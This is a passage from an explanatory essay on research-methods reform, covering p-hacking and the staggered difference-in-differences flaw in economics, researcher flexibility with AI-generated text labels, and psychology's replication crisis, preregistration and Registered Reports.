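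These replies defend individual studies better than the profession's choice of what to study. George Akerlof, one of the two economists behind the adoption-threshold model, argued in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that economists reward precision over importance, so topics that are hard to treat precisely go unstudied. Imbens's argument doesn't answer that objection, because a field whose papers are all sound can still neglect what matters most. It is very hard to establish how much economists have neglected, since nobody records abandoned projects. Olivier Blanchard thought the problem had been worst early on and that economists had since moved to better questions.

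### P-hacking in the new designs

Leamer's complaint about selective reporting applies to the new designs too. An economist with a good instrument still chooses the sample, the control variables and how to measure the outcome. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, examined more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals. They found the most p-hacking and publication bias in studies using instrumental variables, followed by difference-in-differences. The problem wasn't shrinking over time, peer review didn't reduce it, and the top five journals were no better than the rest.

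An earlier draft (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2019) covers about 12,000 tests from 2015. Randomised trials and regression discontinuity studies showed little sign of a jump at the significance threshold. Instrumental-variable results clustered around the 5% threshold, and the draft estimates that about 15% of the marginally significant claims in those papers were misleading.

Economists also test whether an instrument shifts the treatment strongly enough to be useful, and by convention a statistic above 10 passes. These statistics clustered just above 10 as well, apparently because researchers were aiming to pass a test that was meant to protect readers.

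It isn't clear that the change made p-hacking worse, because Brodeur and colleagues compared the new designs with one another and not with the regressions they replaced. The gap between designs is somewhat encouraging. Few of the randomised trials from 2015 mentioned a plan made in advance, yet trials did well, which suggests that a design with fewer choices limits p-hacking by itself. Alternatively, editors may be more willing to publish a null result when it comes from a trial. That would also reduce the bunching, but the gap would then be weak evidence of how researchers behave.

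### A flaw in the standard tool

The usual way of calculating difference-in-differences had a fault that most economists overlooked until about 2018. The fault can appear when groups begin a treatment at different times (staggered adoption), as when states pass similar laws in different years. Economists usually analysed such cases with a two-way fixed effects regression, which adjusts for fixed differences between groups and for changes over time that are common to all groups. It then takes the remaining difference between treated and untreated observations as the effect.

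*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) gives a small example in which this goes badly wrong. To make it concrete, suppose two states adopt a training programme and earnings in both would otherwise have stayed at 10. The programme raises earnings by 1 in a state's first year and by 4 in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
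|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (starts in year 2) | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Late state (starts in year 3) | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The true average effect is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The regression's estimate is the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, the early state gains 1 while the late state, still without the programme, gains nothing. That gives 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3 the late state joins and gains 1. The comparison group is now the early state, which gains 3 because its programme is still becoming more effective. That gives 1 − 3 = −2, and the final estimate is

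(1 − 2)/2 = −0.5

The programme appears to have lowered earnings, although it raised them in every state and every year. The estimate would have been zero if the early state's second-year effect had been 3 instead of 4, and correct if the effect had stayed at 1 throughout. Both states would have followed the same path without the programme, so an economist who correctly defended the parallel-trends assumption would still have got the wrong sign.

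Econometricians have since developed methods that never use already-treated groups as controls. Some compare each newly treated group only with groups that haven't been treated yet. Others use untreated observations to predict what would have happened without treatment. In the example, these methods would give the correct effect of 1 for year 2 and no estimate for year 3, because no untreated state is left by then.

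De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 20% of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* in 2010–2012 used two-way fixed effects to estimate a treatment's effect. Fewer than a tenth of those had staggered adoption, though the fault can arise in other patterns of treatment too. For several years, it was unclear how many published results the fault had spoiled.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, checked 1,430 staggered estimates from 116 papers in ten economics journals. Old and new methods usually agreed, with a correlation of about 0.9. The sign changed in 12.0% or 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the new method, but many of those estimates were close to zero and could have changed sign by chance. Allowing for such noise, Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. The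 new methods were also less precise, with standard errors 9% or 40% larger on average. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2023), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, had anticipated this kind of agreement, arguing that the older regressions rest on assumptions that are almost never exactly true but may often be good approximations.

Results from other fields are less reassuring. Proserpio repeated Hull's procedure for business journals and found sign changes in 18% or 25% of comparisons. Those comparisons include only about 30 papers, so one paper can noticeably change the figures. The disagreements were concentrated in studies where every group was eventually treated or where units entered and left the data. *How Much Should We Trust Staggered Difference-in-Differences Estimates?* (Baker, Larcker and Wang, 2022) re-examined published results and found that the newer methods often led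 to substantially different conclusions.

Even when the average is low, the flaw can mislead someone who relies on an affected paper. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a published, statistically significant estimate that came entirely from comparisons with already-treated units. The effect had the opposite sign in 78% of 108 alternative analyses.

The attention this flaw received may have distracted economists and political scientists from a bigger one. Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, reanalysed 49 political science studies, not all of them staggered. A newer method reversed the sign of the estimated effect in only three. Far more often, the study had too little data to rule out that a mild departure from parallel trends explained the whole effect. Hull's comparison can't detect this problem, because the old and new methods both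 assume parallel trends. Only a small minority of the studies met Chiu, Lan and colleagues' standard for high credibility.

### Choosing among AI measurements

Economists increasingly use AI to turn text and images into data. A model can identify which of a million newspaper articles express uncertainty about economic policy, a job that would once have taken many research assistants. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn that this moves the search for a good result to an earlier stage. Each combination of model, prompt and settings gives a slightly different measure of the same concept, so economists can now try many versions of the data as well as many regressions.

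Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's findings. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. In 94.4% of cases where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. In 68.3% of cases where there was a real effect, at least one combination reversed its direction.

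Honest researchers were also at risk. Even with the best models tested, a reasonable choice of model and prompt led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The rate may be lower today, because those models are well over a year old and Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer such errors. But even highly accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions, particularly for results near the significance threshold.

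Dell and Rambachan argue that checking whether several models agree is a poor safeguard, because models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. They recommend that researchers write down exactly what they want to measure, label a random sample by hand, and use those labels to correct for the model's errors. Suppose a model marks 30% of all articles as expressing uncertainty. In a random sample of 1,000, it marks 31% while careful human readers mark 25%. The model overcounts by 6 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected figure for all articles is 24%. The correction works whatever errors the model makes, provided the sample is random and the human readers apply the definition consistently, although a less accurate model leaves a wider margin of error.

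In Baumann and colleagues' tests, statistical corrections reduced false positives to the expected rate, but the share of real effects missed rose by as much as 60 percentage points. Hand-labelling also can't fix a bad definition of policy uncertainty.

AI agents that write and run code also make the older kind of search easier. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, proposes logging everything an agent tries and then testing the winning method on data kept out of the search. The agents help critics too. Hull assembled a replication sample of about 100 papers in roughly two weeks on a personal laptop, with AI agents doing most of the reading and coding.

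### What economists gained for the price

The clearest gain is that economists can now find and correct a shared mistake much faster. The argument over Ehrlich's death-penalty estimates dragged on because each side could defend its own sample and control variables. Many staggered-adoption papers, by contrast, used the same explicit design, so one algebraic result showed which were at risk of error, and posted data let others check how many were wrong. Researchers also seem to have responded quickly. With one of the two newer methods, Hull found that sign changes were 16 percentage points less common in papers published from 2021 onwards, though other improvements in those papers could explain part of the fall.

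Relying on one design also spread the mistake widely, and it encourages economists to pass over questions the design doesn't fit. LaLonde's comparison with a real trial remains a strong reason to think the change was worthwhile for evaluating specific policies. The case is much weaker for larger questions, such as why drug deaths rose, because the new designs are often little help with them and the older methods have lost prestige.

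## Psychology: the crisis and the spread of preregistration

Experimental psychologists already assigned people to conditions at random, the design that economists were moving towards. Their weak point was how much they could still decide after the data came in. Between 2011 and 2015, a strange result, a fraud and several studies of psychologists' research habits made this weakness hard to ignore.

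### Evidence for precognition

In 2011 the leading journal of social psychology published evidence that people can sense the future. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and eight of the nine gave significant results. In one experiment, 100 Cornell students repeatedly guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. Students found erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, but did no better than chance with other pictures.

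Bem used simple designs and standard statistical tests, and aimed for larger samples than many psychologists did. Anyone who rejected precognition therefore had to explain how a respected colleague could collect so much evidence for it by normal methods. One possible explanation is that he had the flexibility to choose his main hypothesis after seeing the results. Bem presented an effect for erotic pictures as the main hypothesis, but the experiment also included negative, neutral and romantic pictures. Readers would have needed a dated record to be sure that he had chosen the erotic ones beforehand, and psychologists rarely kept such records.

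The effect did not hold up. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists eight replication attempts, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. Bem responded with a meta-analysis of 90 studies that he read as support. Believers and sceptics eventually ran a joint study under strict rules and found no effect, according to *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), a blog post with later updates.

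### A fraud and what it exposed

In September 2011 it emerged, thanks to young whistleblowers, that the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel had been inventing data for years. The investigating committees found fraud in 55 publications, and ten doctoral theses he supervised were also tainted, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). In a letter with the other two committee chairs, Levelt (2013) pointed out that 70 co-authors and many journal reviewers had worked on Stapel's 137 publications without suspecting fraud.

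Spellman, Gilbert and Corker (2018) call the fraud the most shocking of these events but the least relevant to reform. Preregistration can't stop someone from making up data. However, the committees also found bad practice in studies with real data. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, quote a case in which an article cited a six-item questionnaire but its dataset contained only four of the items. Another experiment used the same questionnaire and left out a different two. The committees saw no explanation except a wish to confirm the hypothesis, and a reviewer who saw only the article could not have noticed the omission.

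### How a few choices multiply false positives

Weeks after the Stapel scandal broke, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated in *False-Positive Psychology* how often this kind of flexibility produces false positives. They simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, each starting with 20 observations per condition, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom in the analysis would find at least one significant result.

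| Freedom the researcher uses | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Measure two related outcomes, and test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 observations per condition, and add 10 more if the result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, and compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Both of the first two freedoms | 14.4% |
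| The first three | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If the four risks were independent, together they would produce a false positive about 36% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because a researcher can combine the options into dozens of possible analyses. Repeated checking also produces more false positives than one might expect. Someone who starts with 10 observations per condition, tests after each additional one, and stops when the result is significant or the count reaches 50 will get a false positive 22% of the time.

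Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment with real participants that appeared to show that a song can make people younger. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles song were almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference.

Every statement in that account was true, and it met the reporting standards of the day, but it left a lot out. The full study had 34 students and a third song. The team had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had collected ten other measures besides birth date and father's age, including political orientation and the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap shrank to 0.9 years, and chance alone would produce a gap at least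 that large about a third of the time.

### How common the practices were

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed psychologists to estimate how many behave like this, which a simulation can't show. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 replied anonymously. In one version of the survey, more truthful answers earned a larger donation to charity. The researchers scored truthfulness with a formula that compared people's answers about themselves with their guesses about others.

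In that version, 67% admitted leaving some of their measured outcomes out of a paper, 58% admitted checking whether a result was significant before deciding whether to collect more data, 50% admitted reporting only the studies that "worked", and 35% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted. Only 1.7% admitted falsifying data. Of those who completed the survey, 94% admitted at least one of the ten practices, and people who admitted a practice generally thought it defensible.

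Almost two-thirds of the psychologists contacted did not respond, and those who did may not be typical. The questions also covered a whole career, and in a smaller survey by the same team, 64% of admissions were to practices used only once or twice. The results show that these practices were normal, but not how many published findings were false.

### One hundred replications

In 2012 another team failed to reproduce a famous finding that reminders of old age make people walk more slowly. Psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman then circulated an email calling for systematic replications. Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, had already begun organising some. His effort grew into the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 contributors. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, published in 2015, reported the group's attempts to repeat 100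 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. The teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to comment on their plans, and registered those plans publicly.

Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a significant effect. Only 35 of the replications of those 97 studies (36%) found a significant effect in the same direction, and the average effect was half its original size. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. One possible reason is that cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under several conditions, which makes real effects easier to detect.

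The collaboration calculated that about 89 replications should have succeeded if all the original effects were real and accurately measured. If p-hacking and publication bias had inflated the original estimates, the replications were more likely to miss real effects, so 36% is not an estimate of the share of findings that were true. The 100 studies were also not a random sample, because teams chose from short lists and tended to pass over work that needed rare participants or expensive equipment. Even so, the fall from 97% to 36% is far too large for chance to explain.

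### Why earlier warnings had little effect

Psychologists had known since Cohen's 1962 review that their studies were too small. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989), in *Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?*, re-examined the journal Cohen had reviewed. Median power to detect a medium-sized effect had fallen from 46% in 1960 to 37% in 1984, when only 2 of 64 experiments mentioned power.

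With power that low, most studies should fail to find a significant result even if every hypothesis is true, yet nearly all published results were significant. The usual explanation was that researchers left their failed studies unpublished, in a "file drawer". Nelson and colleagues think this is mostly wrong, because few researchers abandon a study after one disappointing analysis. Most will drop an outlier, look at a subgroup or try another measure, and they often find something they can publish. If Nelson and colleagues are right, the file drawer mostly contains failed analyses of published studies.

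This would explain why the warnings didn't work. A professor who ran hundreds of small experiments and saw most of them fail would soon recruit more participants. P-hacking removed that feedback, so Cohen's advice seemed to apply to other people. The explanation fits the practices that John and colleagues' respondents admitted to. But half of them also said they had left out whole studies, so the file drawer was real too.

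Nelson and colleagues add that earlier critics, including Leamer in economics, had neither shown how serious the problem was nor offered a practical way to prevent it. They are partly explaining the success of their own article. In a retrospective, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) concede that the same changes might have happened without it. They recall that psychologists had known selective reporting was wrong but saw it as a minor offense, like jaywalking, and that the simulations convinced the three of them it was closer to robbing a bank.

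### From disclosure to preregistration

"False-Positive Psychology" (2011) proposed disclosure rather than preregistration. Researchers would report every measure, condition and exclusion, and their rule for when to stop collecting data. They would also include at least 20 participants per condition or give a good reason for having fewer.

That minimum of 20 per condition turned out to be a mistake. A sample that size is too small to reliably detect that men weigh more than women. Simmons and colleagues later found 23 empirical articles in three journals that cited their recommendations, but only four claimed to follow all the disclosure rules. Authors most often cited the minimum, sometimes to justify samples barely above it.

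By then the three had become advocates of preregistration, mainly because readers can verify it. An author who honestly planned an unusual exclusion can also prove it. In December 2015 they launched AsPredicted, a website that reduces preregistration to eight questions. A psychologist who wanted to test the Beatles' effect on age could complete one like this:

1. **Existing data:** none collected so far.
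2. **Question:** does hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" make people younger?
3. **Outcome:** age, calculated from date of birth.
4. **Conditions:** two, the Beatles song and an instrumental piece.
5. **Analysis:** one comparison of average age between the groups, with no adjustments.
6. **Exclusions:** nobody who gives a date of birth.
7. **Sample size:** 100 people per group, with no analysis until the last has taken part.
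8. **Anything else:** father's age, for exploratory analysis only.

The site turns the answers into a time-stamped one-page document, which stays private until the psychologist releases it, so that rivals can't steal the idea. The psychologist then runs the study, reports the planned comparison whatever the result, and links to the document. The adjustment for father's age may still appear in the article, but readers can see that it wasn't the main test. The psychologist doesn't need to predict a result, because the analysis plan is what limits p-hacking.

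### Registered Reports

A journal can still reject a preregistered study because its result is dull, but not if the study is a Registered Report. The neuroscientist Chris Chambers introduced this format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and hundreds of journals have since adopted it.

Authors first submit only an introduction, a method and an analysis plan, sometimes with pilot data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the study could answer it. They can ask for a larger sample or a better control condition while such changes are still possible. If the editor is satisfied, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, which is called in-principle acceptance. The authors register the approved plan, collect the data and submit the full article, labelling any unplanned analyses. Reviewers then check that the authors followed the plan and that the conclusions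 fit the data. They can object to a botched experiment or an unexplained change to the plan, but not to a null result.

### What made preregistration spread

In 2012, Nosek and Jeffrey Spies released the Open Science Framework, a free website where researchers can store and register their work. A year later they founded the Center for Open Science to run it, with money from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Psychologists had a free registry before most journals showed any interest in preregistration.

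The Center then set out to make preregistration easy, normal, rewarding and eventually compulsory, in roughly that order. It designed badges that journals could print on articles with open data, open materials or a preregistration. *Psychological Science* adopted them in 2014 under its editor Eric Eich, who also introduced disclosure rules like those that Simmons and colleagues had proposed. Through the Preregistration Challenge, the Center offered $1,000 each to 1,000 researchers who preregistered a study and published the outcome. In 2015 Nosek and a large group of colleagues published the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, eight standards from which journals could choose. Each has three levels of strictness, so a hesitant editor could start by only requiring authors to state whether they had preregistered.

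Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed, but sympathetic editors were clearly important. Simine Vazire brought in disclosure rules at *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, and Bobbie Spellman backed the reformers as editor of *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. Simmons and two fellow reformers had the impression that younger researchers took up the new practices fastest. They didn't measure this, but it is plausible, since younger researchers had fewer old findings to defend.

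Preregistration also avoids two of the obstacles in the models of how methods spread. Reviewers can easily check whether a paper links to a preregistration, though they can seldom detect p-hacking in the finished paper. A psychologist can learn to answer eight questions in an afternoon, so the field didn't have to wait for a new generation of researchers. AsPredicted had more than 1,000 users in its first year.

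### Resistance

Some prominent psychologists objected from the start. Norbert Schwarz criticised *False-Positive Psychology* at a 2012 conference of social and personality psychologists, and then in an email to several thousand members of the society that organised it. The editorial board of the *Journal of Consumer Research* rejected the disclosure rules, warning that they could dull "some of the joy scholars may find in their craft". By the time Simmons and colleagues published their retrospective, none of the American Psychological Association's top journals had adopted such rules.

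Researchers worried that preregistration would take the joy out of research, partly because it might discourage discovery. Many findings begin as a surprise in the data, and researchers feared that reviewers would come to distrust anything unplanned. As reformers replied, preregistration still allows exploration, but researchers depend on editors who will publish work that is openly labeled exploratory.

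Researchers who analyse existing data had a better objection, because they can't register a plan before the data exist. Simmons and colleagues accept this. They recommend that these researchers disclose everything and show that the result survives many other reasonable analyses, which is close to what Leamer asked of economists.

Other critics felt that reformers were accusing the whole field. The European Association of Social Psychologists and a section of the British Psychological Society complained that the Stapel report had singled out social psychology. Levelt and the other committee chairs replied that their task had not included comparing sciences, and accepted that social psychology was probably not unique. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, an opinion piece in Univers, went further and demanded an apology. It pointed out that Stapel's reviewers had been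 reading the work of a star scientist with a spotless reputation, whereas the committees already knew about the fraud. That is a fair defence of individual reviewers, but it also suggests that peer review relied heavily on trust.

Self-interest probably also played a part. A psychologist's standing often rests on a few well-known findings, so a failed replication can feel like a personal attack. But reformers wrote much of the published account of this opposition, and they had little reason to present its strongest arguments.

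### How common preregistration has become

Estimates of the share of articles that include a preregistration range from 7% to 43% for the same year. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, drew random samples of 200 empirical articles. Simonsohn (2023), in *Preregistration Prevalence*, checked every 2022 paper in four top journals that publish experiments. *A Methodological Metamorphosis* covers 15,634 empirical articles from six leading journals over twenty years, half of them coded with the help of language models. Crede, Dunlop and colleagues reviewed five journals that publish research on work and organisations.

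| Articles | Year | Share with a preregistration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All psychology journals | 2014–2017 | 2% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| All psychology journals | 2022 | 7% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| The 50 journals with the highest impact factors | 2022 | 14% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| Four top journals that publish experiments | 2022 | 43% | Simonsohn |
| Six leading journals | 2024 | 40% | *A Methodological Metamorphosis* |
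| Five organisational journals | 2024 | About 14% | Crede and colleagues |

Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of research in each sample. Reformers designed preregistration with experiments in mind, but about 70% of the articles in Hardwicke and colleagues' samples reported no experiment. If every preregistration they found had been for an experiment, 24% of experimental articles across the field and 56% of those in the high-impact journals would have had one. The real shares must be lower, because some of the preregistrations were for other kinds of study.

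Hardwicke and colleagues also counted only preregistrations they could open. Including those with dead links or unclear instructions would raise their 2022 figures to 8.5% for the field as a whole and 16% for the high-impact journals. With only 200 articles per sample, the estimates are imprecise, and the range for the field as a whole is 2.5% to 12%. Of the 27 preregistrations in the high-impact journals, 11 were in medical registries, so those 11 may be due more to the rules for clinical trials than to the efforts of psychology's reformers.

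Simonsohn's figure counts a paper if at least one of its studies was preregistered, and papers in these journals often report several studies. The 43% for 2022 and the 40% for 2024 cover different journals, so the difference doesn't show a decline. According to *A Methodological Metamorphosis*, almost no articles in its six journals had a preregistration between 2004 and 2012.

Surveys of researchers give even higher figures. In one cited by Crede and colleagues, about half of psychologists said they had preregistered hypotheses. Someone who has preregistered only once can say yes, even if most of their articles have no preregistration.

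Preregistration went from almost unknown to common for experiments in leading journals in about a decade, but most psychology research was still not preregistered. Few journals require it, and in 2023 Simonsohn was still urging them to make researchers either preregister their experiments or explain why they hadn't. An assessment of 90 psychology journals, which Hardwicke and colleagues cite, found that most had no explicit policy on a range of transparent research practices.

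## Psychology: what preregistration achieved and what it cost

Reformers expected preregistered studies to report fewer positive results (those that support a hypothesis), because researchers could no longer adjust an analysis until it produced one. The evidence on whether this happened is mixed, possibly because many early plans left room for adjustment and many researchers didn't follow their plans.

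### Plans that researchers changed

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 23 articles that earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 plans, but the researchers had to exclude 11 of them. For four, they couldn't tell which document was the final version. The other seven lacked basic details, and six of those left out how the data would be analysed.

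Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans exactly and one disclosed every change. The other 24 departed from their plans in at least one way that the article didn't fully disclose. These changes most often involved the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12).

Many of the changes were probably harmless. Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the papers' authors, and most replied. Some had changed an analysis because a reviewer asked them to. Others had removed duplicate responses from the same internet address and thought this too routine to mention. Claesen and colleagues also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so departures from careful plans were easier to catch. They stress that a departure from the plan isn't evidence of p-hacking. But they didn't measure how much the changes affected the results, and preregistration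 is meant to expose choices like an unplanned exclusion rule.

van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, examined 300 preregistered studies. Plans often lacked detail, and undisclosed changes were again frequent. The team found no sign of improvement over time, which makes it harder to dismiss the problem as inexperience. However, the studies came out within about three years of each other, so a trend would have been hard to see.

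Uri Simonsohn, who helped design the AsPredicted website, thinks the team asked too much of a plan. In *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique* (Simonsohn, 2024), he points out that they marked plans down for leaving out things most readers would assume, such as the usual 5% significance level. The lowest-rated AsPredicted plan scored 8 out of 100, yet it gave a hypothesis (circling "we" instead of "I" improves spatial memory), one outcome, two conditions, an analysis and a target of 130 participants. According to Simonsohn, these details were enough to block all four freedoms that "False-Positive Psychology" simulated, although the plan didn't say whom the researchers would exclude.

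Simonsohn also found a flaw in the team's comparison of the two preregistration forms, in which Open Science Framework plans had scored better than AsPredicted plans. About 85% of the Framework's plans came from the Preregistration Challenge, where staff checked each plan for detail before its authors could win the $1,000. Nobody had screened the AsPredicted plans. This undermines the comparison, but not the finding about undisclosed changes.

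An earlier study, *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020), compared 53 plans written on a structured form with 53 written on an open-ended one. The structured form left less room for p-hacking, but neither form eliminated it. The study has a similar weakness, because the structured plans were also independently reviewed for completeness, which may explain some of the difference.

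### Whether preregistered studies find less

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, took 193 preregistered studies and matched each with an unregistered one from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They left out Registered Reports, the articles that journals accept before the results exist. Positive results made up 69% of the total in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36, but chance could explain the difference.

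Earlier comparisons had found a gap. Scheel and colleagues' *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. Toth and colleagues, and separately Schäfer and Schwarz, grouped Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies.

| Comparison | Preregistered group | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, not preregistered |
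|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

Publication bias probably explains part of this pattern. A journal can still reject an ordinary preregistered study because its result is null, and the authors may not bother to submit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that psychologists run 100 such studies and half give positive results. If journals publish 90% of the positive results and 40% of the null ones, 45 positive and 20 null results appear, so 69% of the published results are positive. If all 100 studies had been Registered Reports, journals would have published every result and 50% would be positive, even if researchers analysed the data just as honestly in both cases.

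Other differences may have widened the gap that Scheel and colleagues found. Many of their Registered Reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original result. Researchers may also choose the format for risky hypotheses, since they can publish whatever the results.

Publication bias can't explain why ordinary preregistered studies looked so much like unregistered ones, since both face the same editors. The way the team counted results may partly explain the similarity. For preregistered studies, they counted one result per planned hypothesis. The other studies had no plan, so the team counted everything in the results section except checks and analyses labelled exploratory. That probably included tests nobody had made a prediction about, which would lower the share of positive results. The share for unregistered studies was 68%, well below the 79% to 96%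 in research that looked only at main or first hypotheses.

The estimate is also imprecise. The 99% confidence interval for the preregistered share runs from about 55% to 79%. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues later concluded that preregistration "did not appear to prevent P hacking". Their data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a moderate benefit.

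Brain research offers some evidence that preregistered studies report significant results less often. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of 515 studies of links between brain measures and psychological traits, found that 81% of the preregistered studies and 97% of the rest reported at least one significant link. But only 26 of the studies mentioned a preregistration, and a few of those were replications.

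The matched comparison gives clearer evidence about planning. A power analysis calculates how many participants are needed to detect an effect of a given size. Of the preregistered studies, 55% used one to set their sample size, compared with 23% of the others. The median sample was also larger, at 216 people compared with 116. It's hard to say how much of this preregistration caused, because more careful researchers may be more likely to preregister. In the brain studies, the preregistered samples were no larger than the rest.

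### Stronger results across the field

Comparing articles with and without a plan could miss a change in habits that affected everyone. Bogdan (2025) therefore tracked p-values across the whole field in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, using 240,355 empirical articles from 2004 to 2024. A result counts as significant if its p-value is below .05, but results between .01 and .05 have replicated much less often than stronger ones. The share of these weak results fell in every branch of psychology.

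Less p-hacking would produce such a fall, because researchers who stop as soon as a result becomes significant tend to get p-values just under .05. Larger samples would also produce it. When a study with a 50% chance of detecting a real effect gets a significant result, the p-value is between .01 and .05 about 46% of the time. Doubling the sample and changing nothing else lowers that figure to 27%.

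Samples did grow by about that much, or more. Bogdan reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* that the median sample in social psychology was around 80 to 100 people for most of 2004–2014 and has since reached about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology are 50% to 100% larger than a decade ago. Larger samples are an improvement that reformers had been asking for, but the stronger p-values don't show that psychologists p-hack less. Preregistration can't have directly caused much of this change, since most psychology articles still don't include a preregistration.

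### Replications of work from before the reforms

Repeating a field's studies is the most direct test of its findings. The SCORE replications, published in *Nature* in April 2026, tested 274 claims from 164 papers. They produced a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of all the papers and 49.0% of the 58 psychology papers. In psychology, the median correlation fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications.

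The replications were large enough that the typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. If the original estimates had been accurate, far more than half of them should have succeeded. Some shortfall was inevitable because the teams repeated only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates.

The result mostly measures psychology before its reforms took hold. The papers tested in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* date from 2009 to 2018, when preregistration was still rare. Replication rates didn't differ significantly by year of publication, which is unsurprising if few authors had changed their methods. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, suggests that reforms since then might have made findings more repeatable. To find out, someone would have to run a similar project on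 papers from the 2020s.

The difference between SCORE's 49% and the 36% that the Open Science Collaboration found for papers from 2008 is weak evidence of improvement. The two projects chose papers from different journals in different ways, and with only 58 psychology papers, the SCORE figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

### A retracted success story

In 2023 a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to show that the reforms worked. John Protzko and 16 colleagues, including Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson, reported attempts to replicate 16 new findings from four laboratories that had used large samples, preregistration and open materials. Of these attempts, 86% succeeded. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* cited the project as evidence that preregistration and similar practices can greatly raise the replication rate.

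Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the design couldn't support a causal claim, because the project had no comparison group of findings from laboratories that worked in the old way. The laboratories had also picked the 16 findings after pilot studies. If they took forward only the effects that looked strong, a high success rate might reflect that choice more than the methods they used afterwards.

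The paper also stated that its analyses were preregistered, but the analyses behind its main claim were not. The project had begun as a test of whether effects shrink as researchers repeat the studies. In 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months, the journal retracted the paper. The retraction notice cited the missing preregistration, misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting, and measures and analyses chosen "with knowledge of the data". The authors accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed other criticisms.

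The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the investigation, found only a handful of the preregistrations that the paper claimed for its pilot studies. She also found that it sometimes used "original discoveries" for effects from the pilots and sometimes for effects from the later studies. Two reviewers had asked about the pilots before publication. In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman noted that many published papers have similar faults and are never retracted. He thought a higher standard might be fair for a paper about reforming science.

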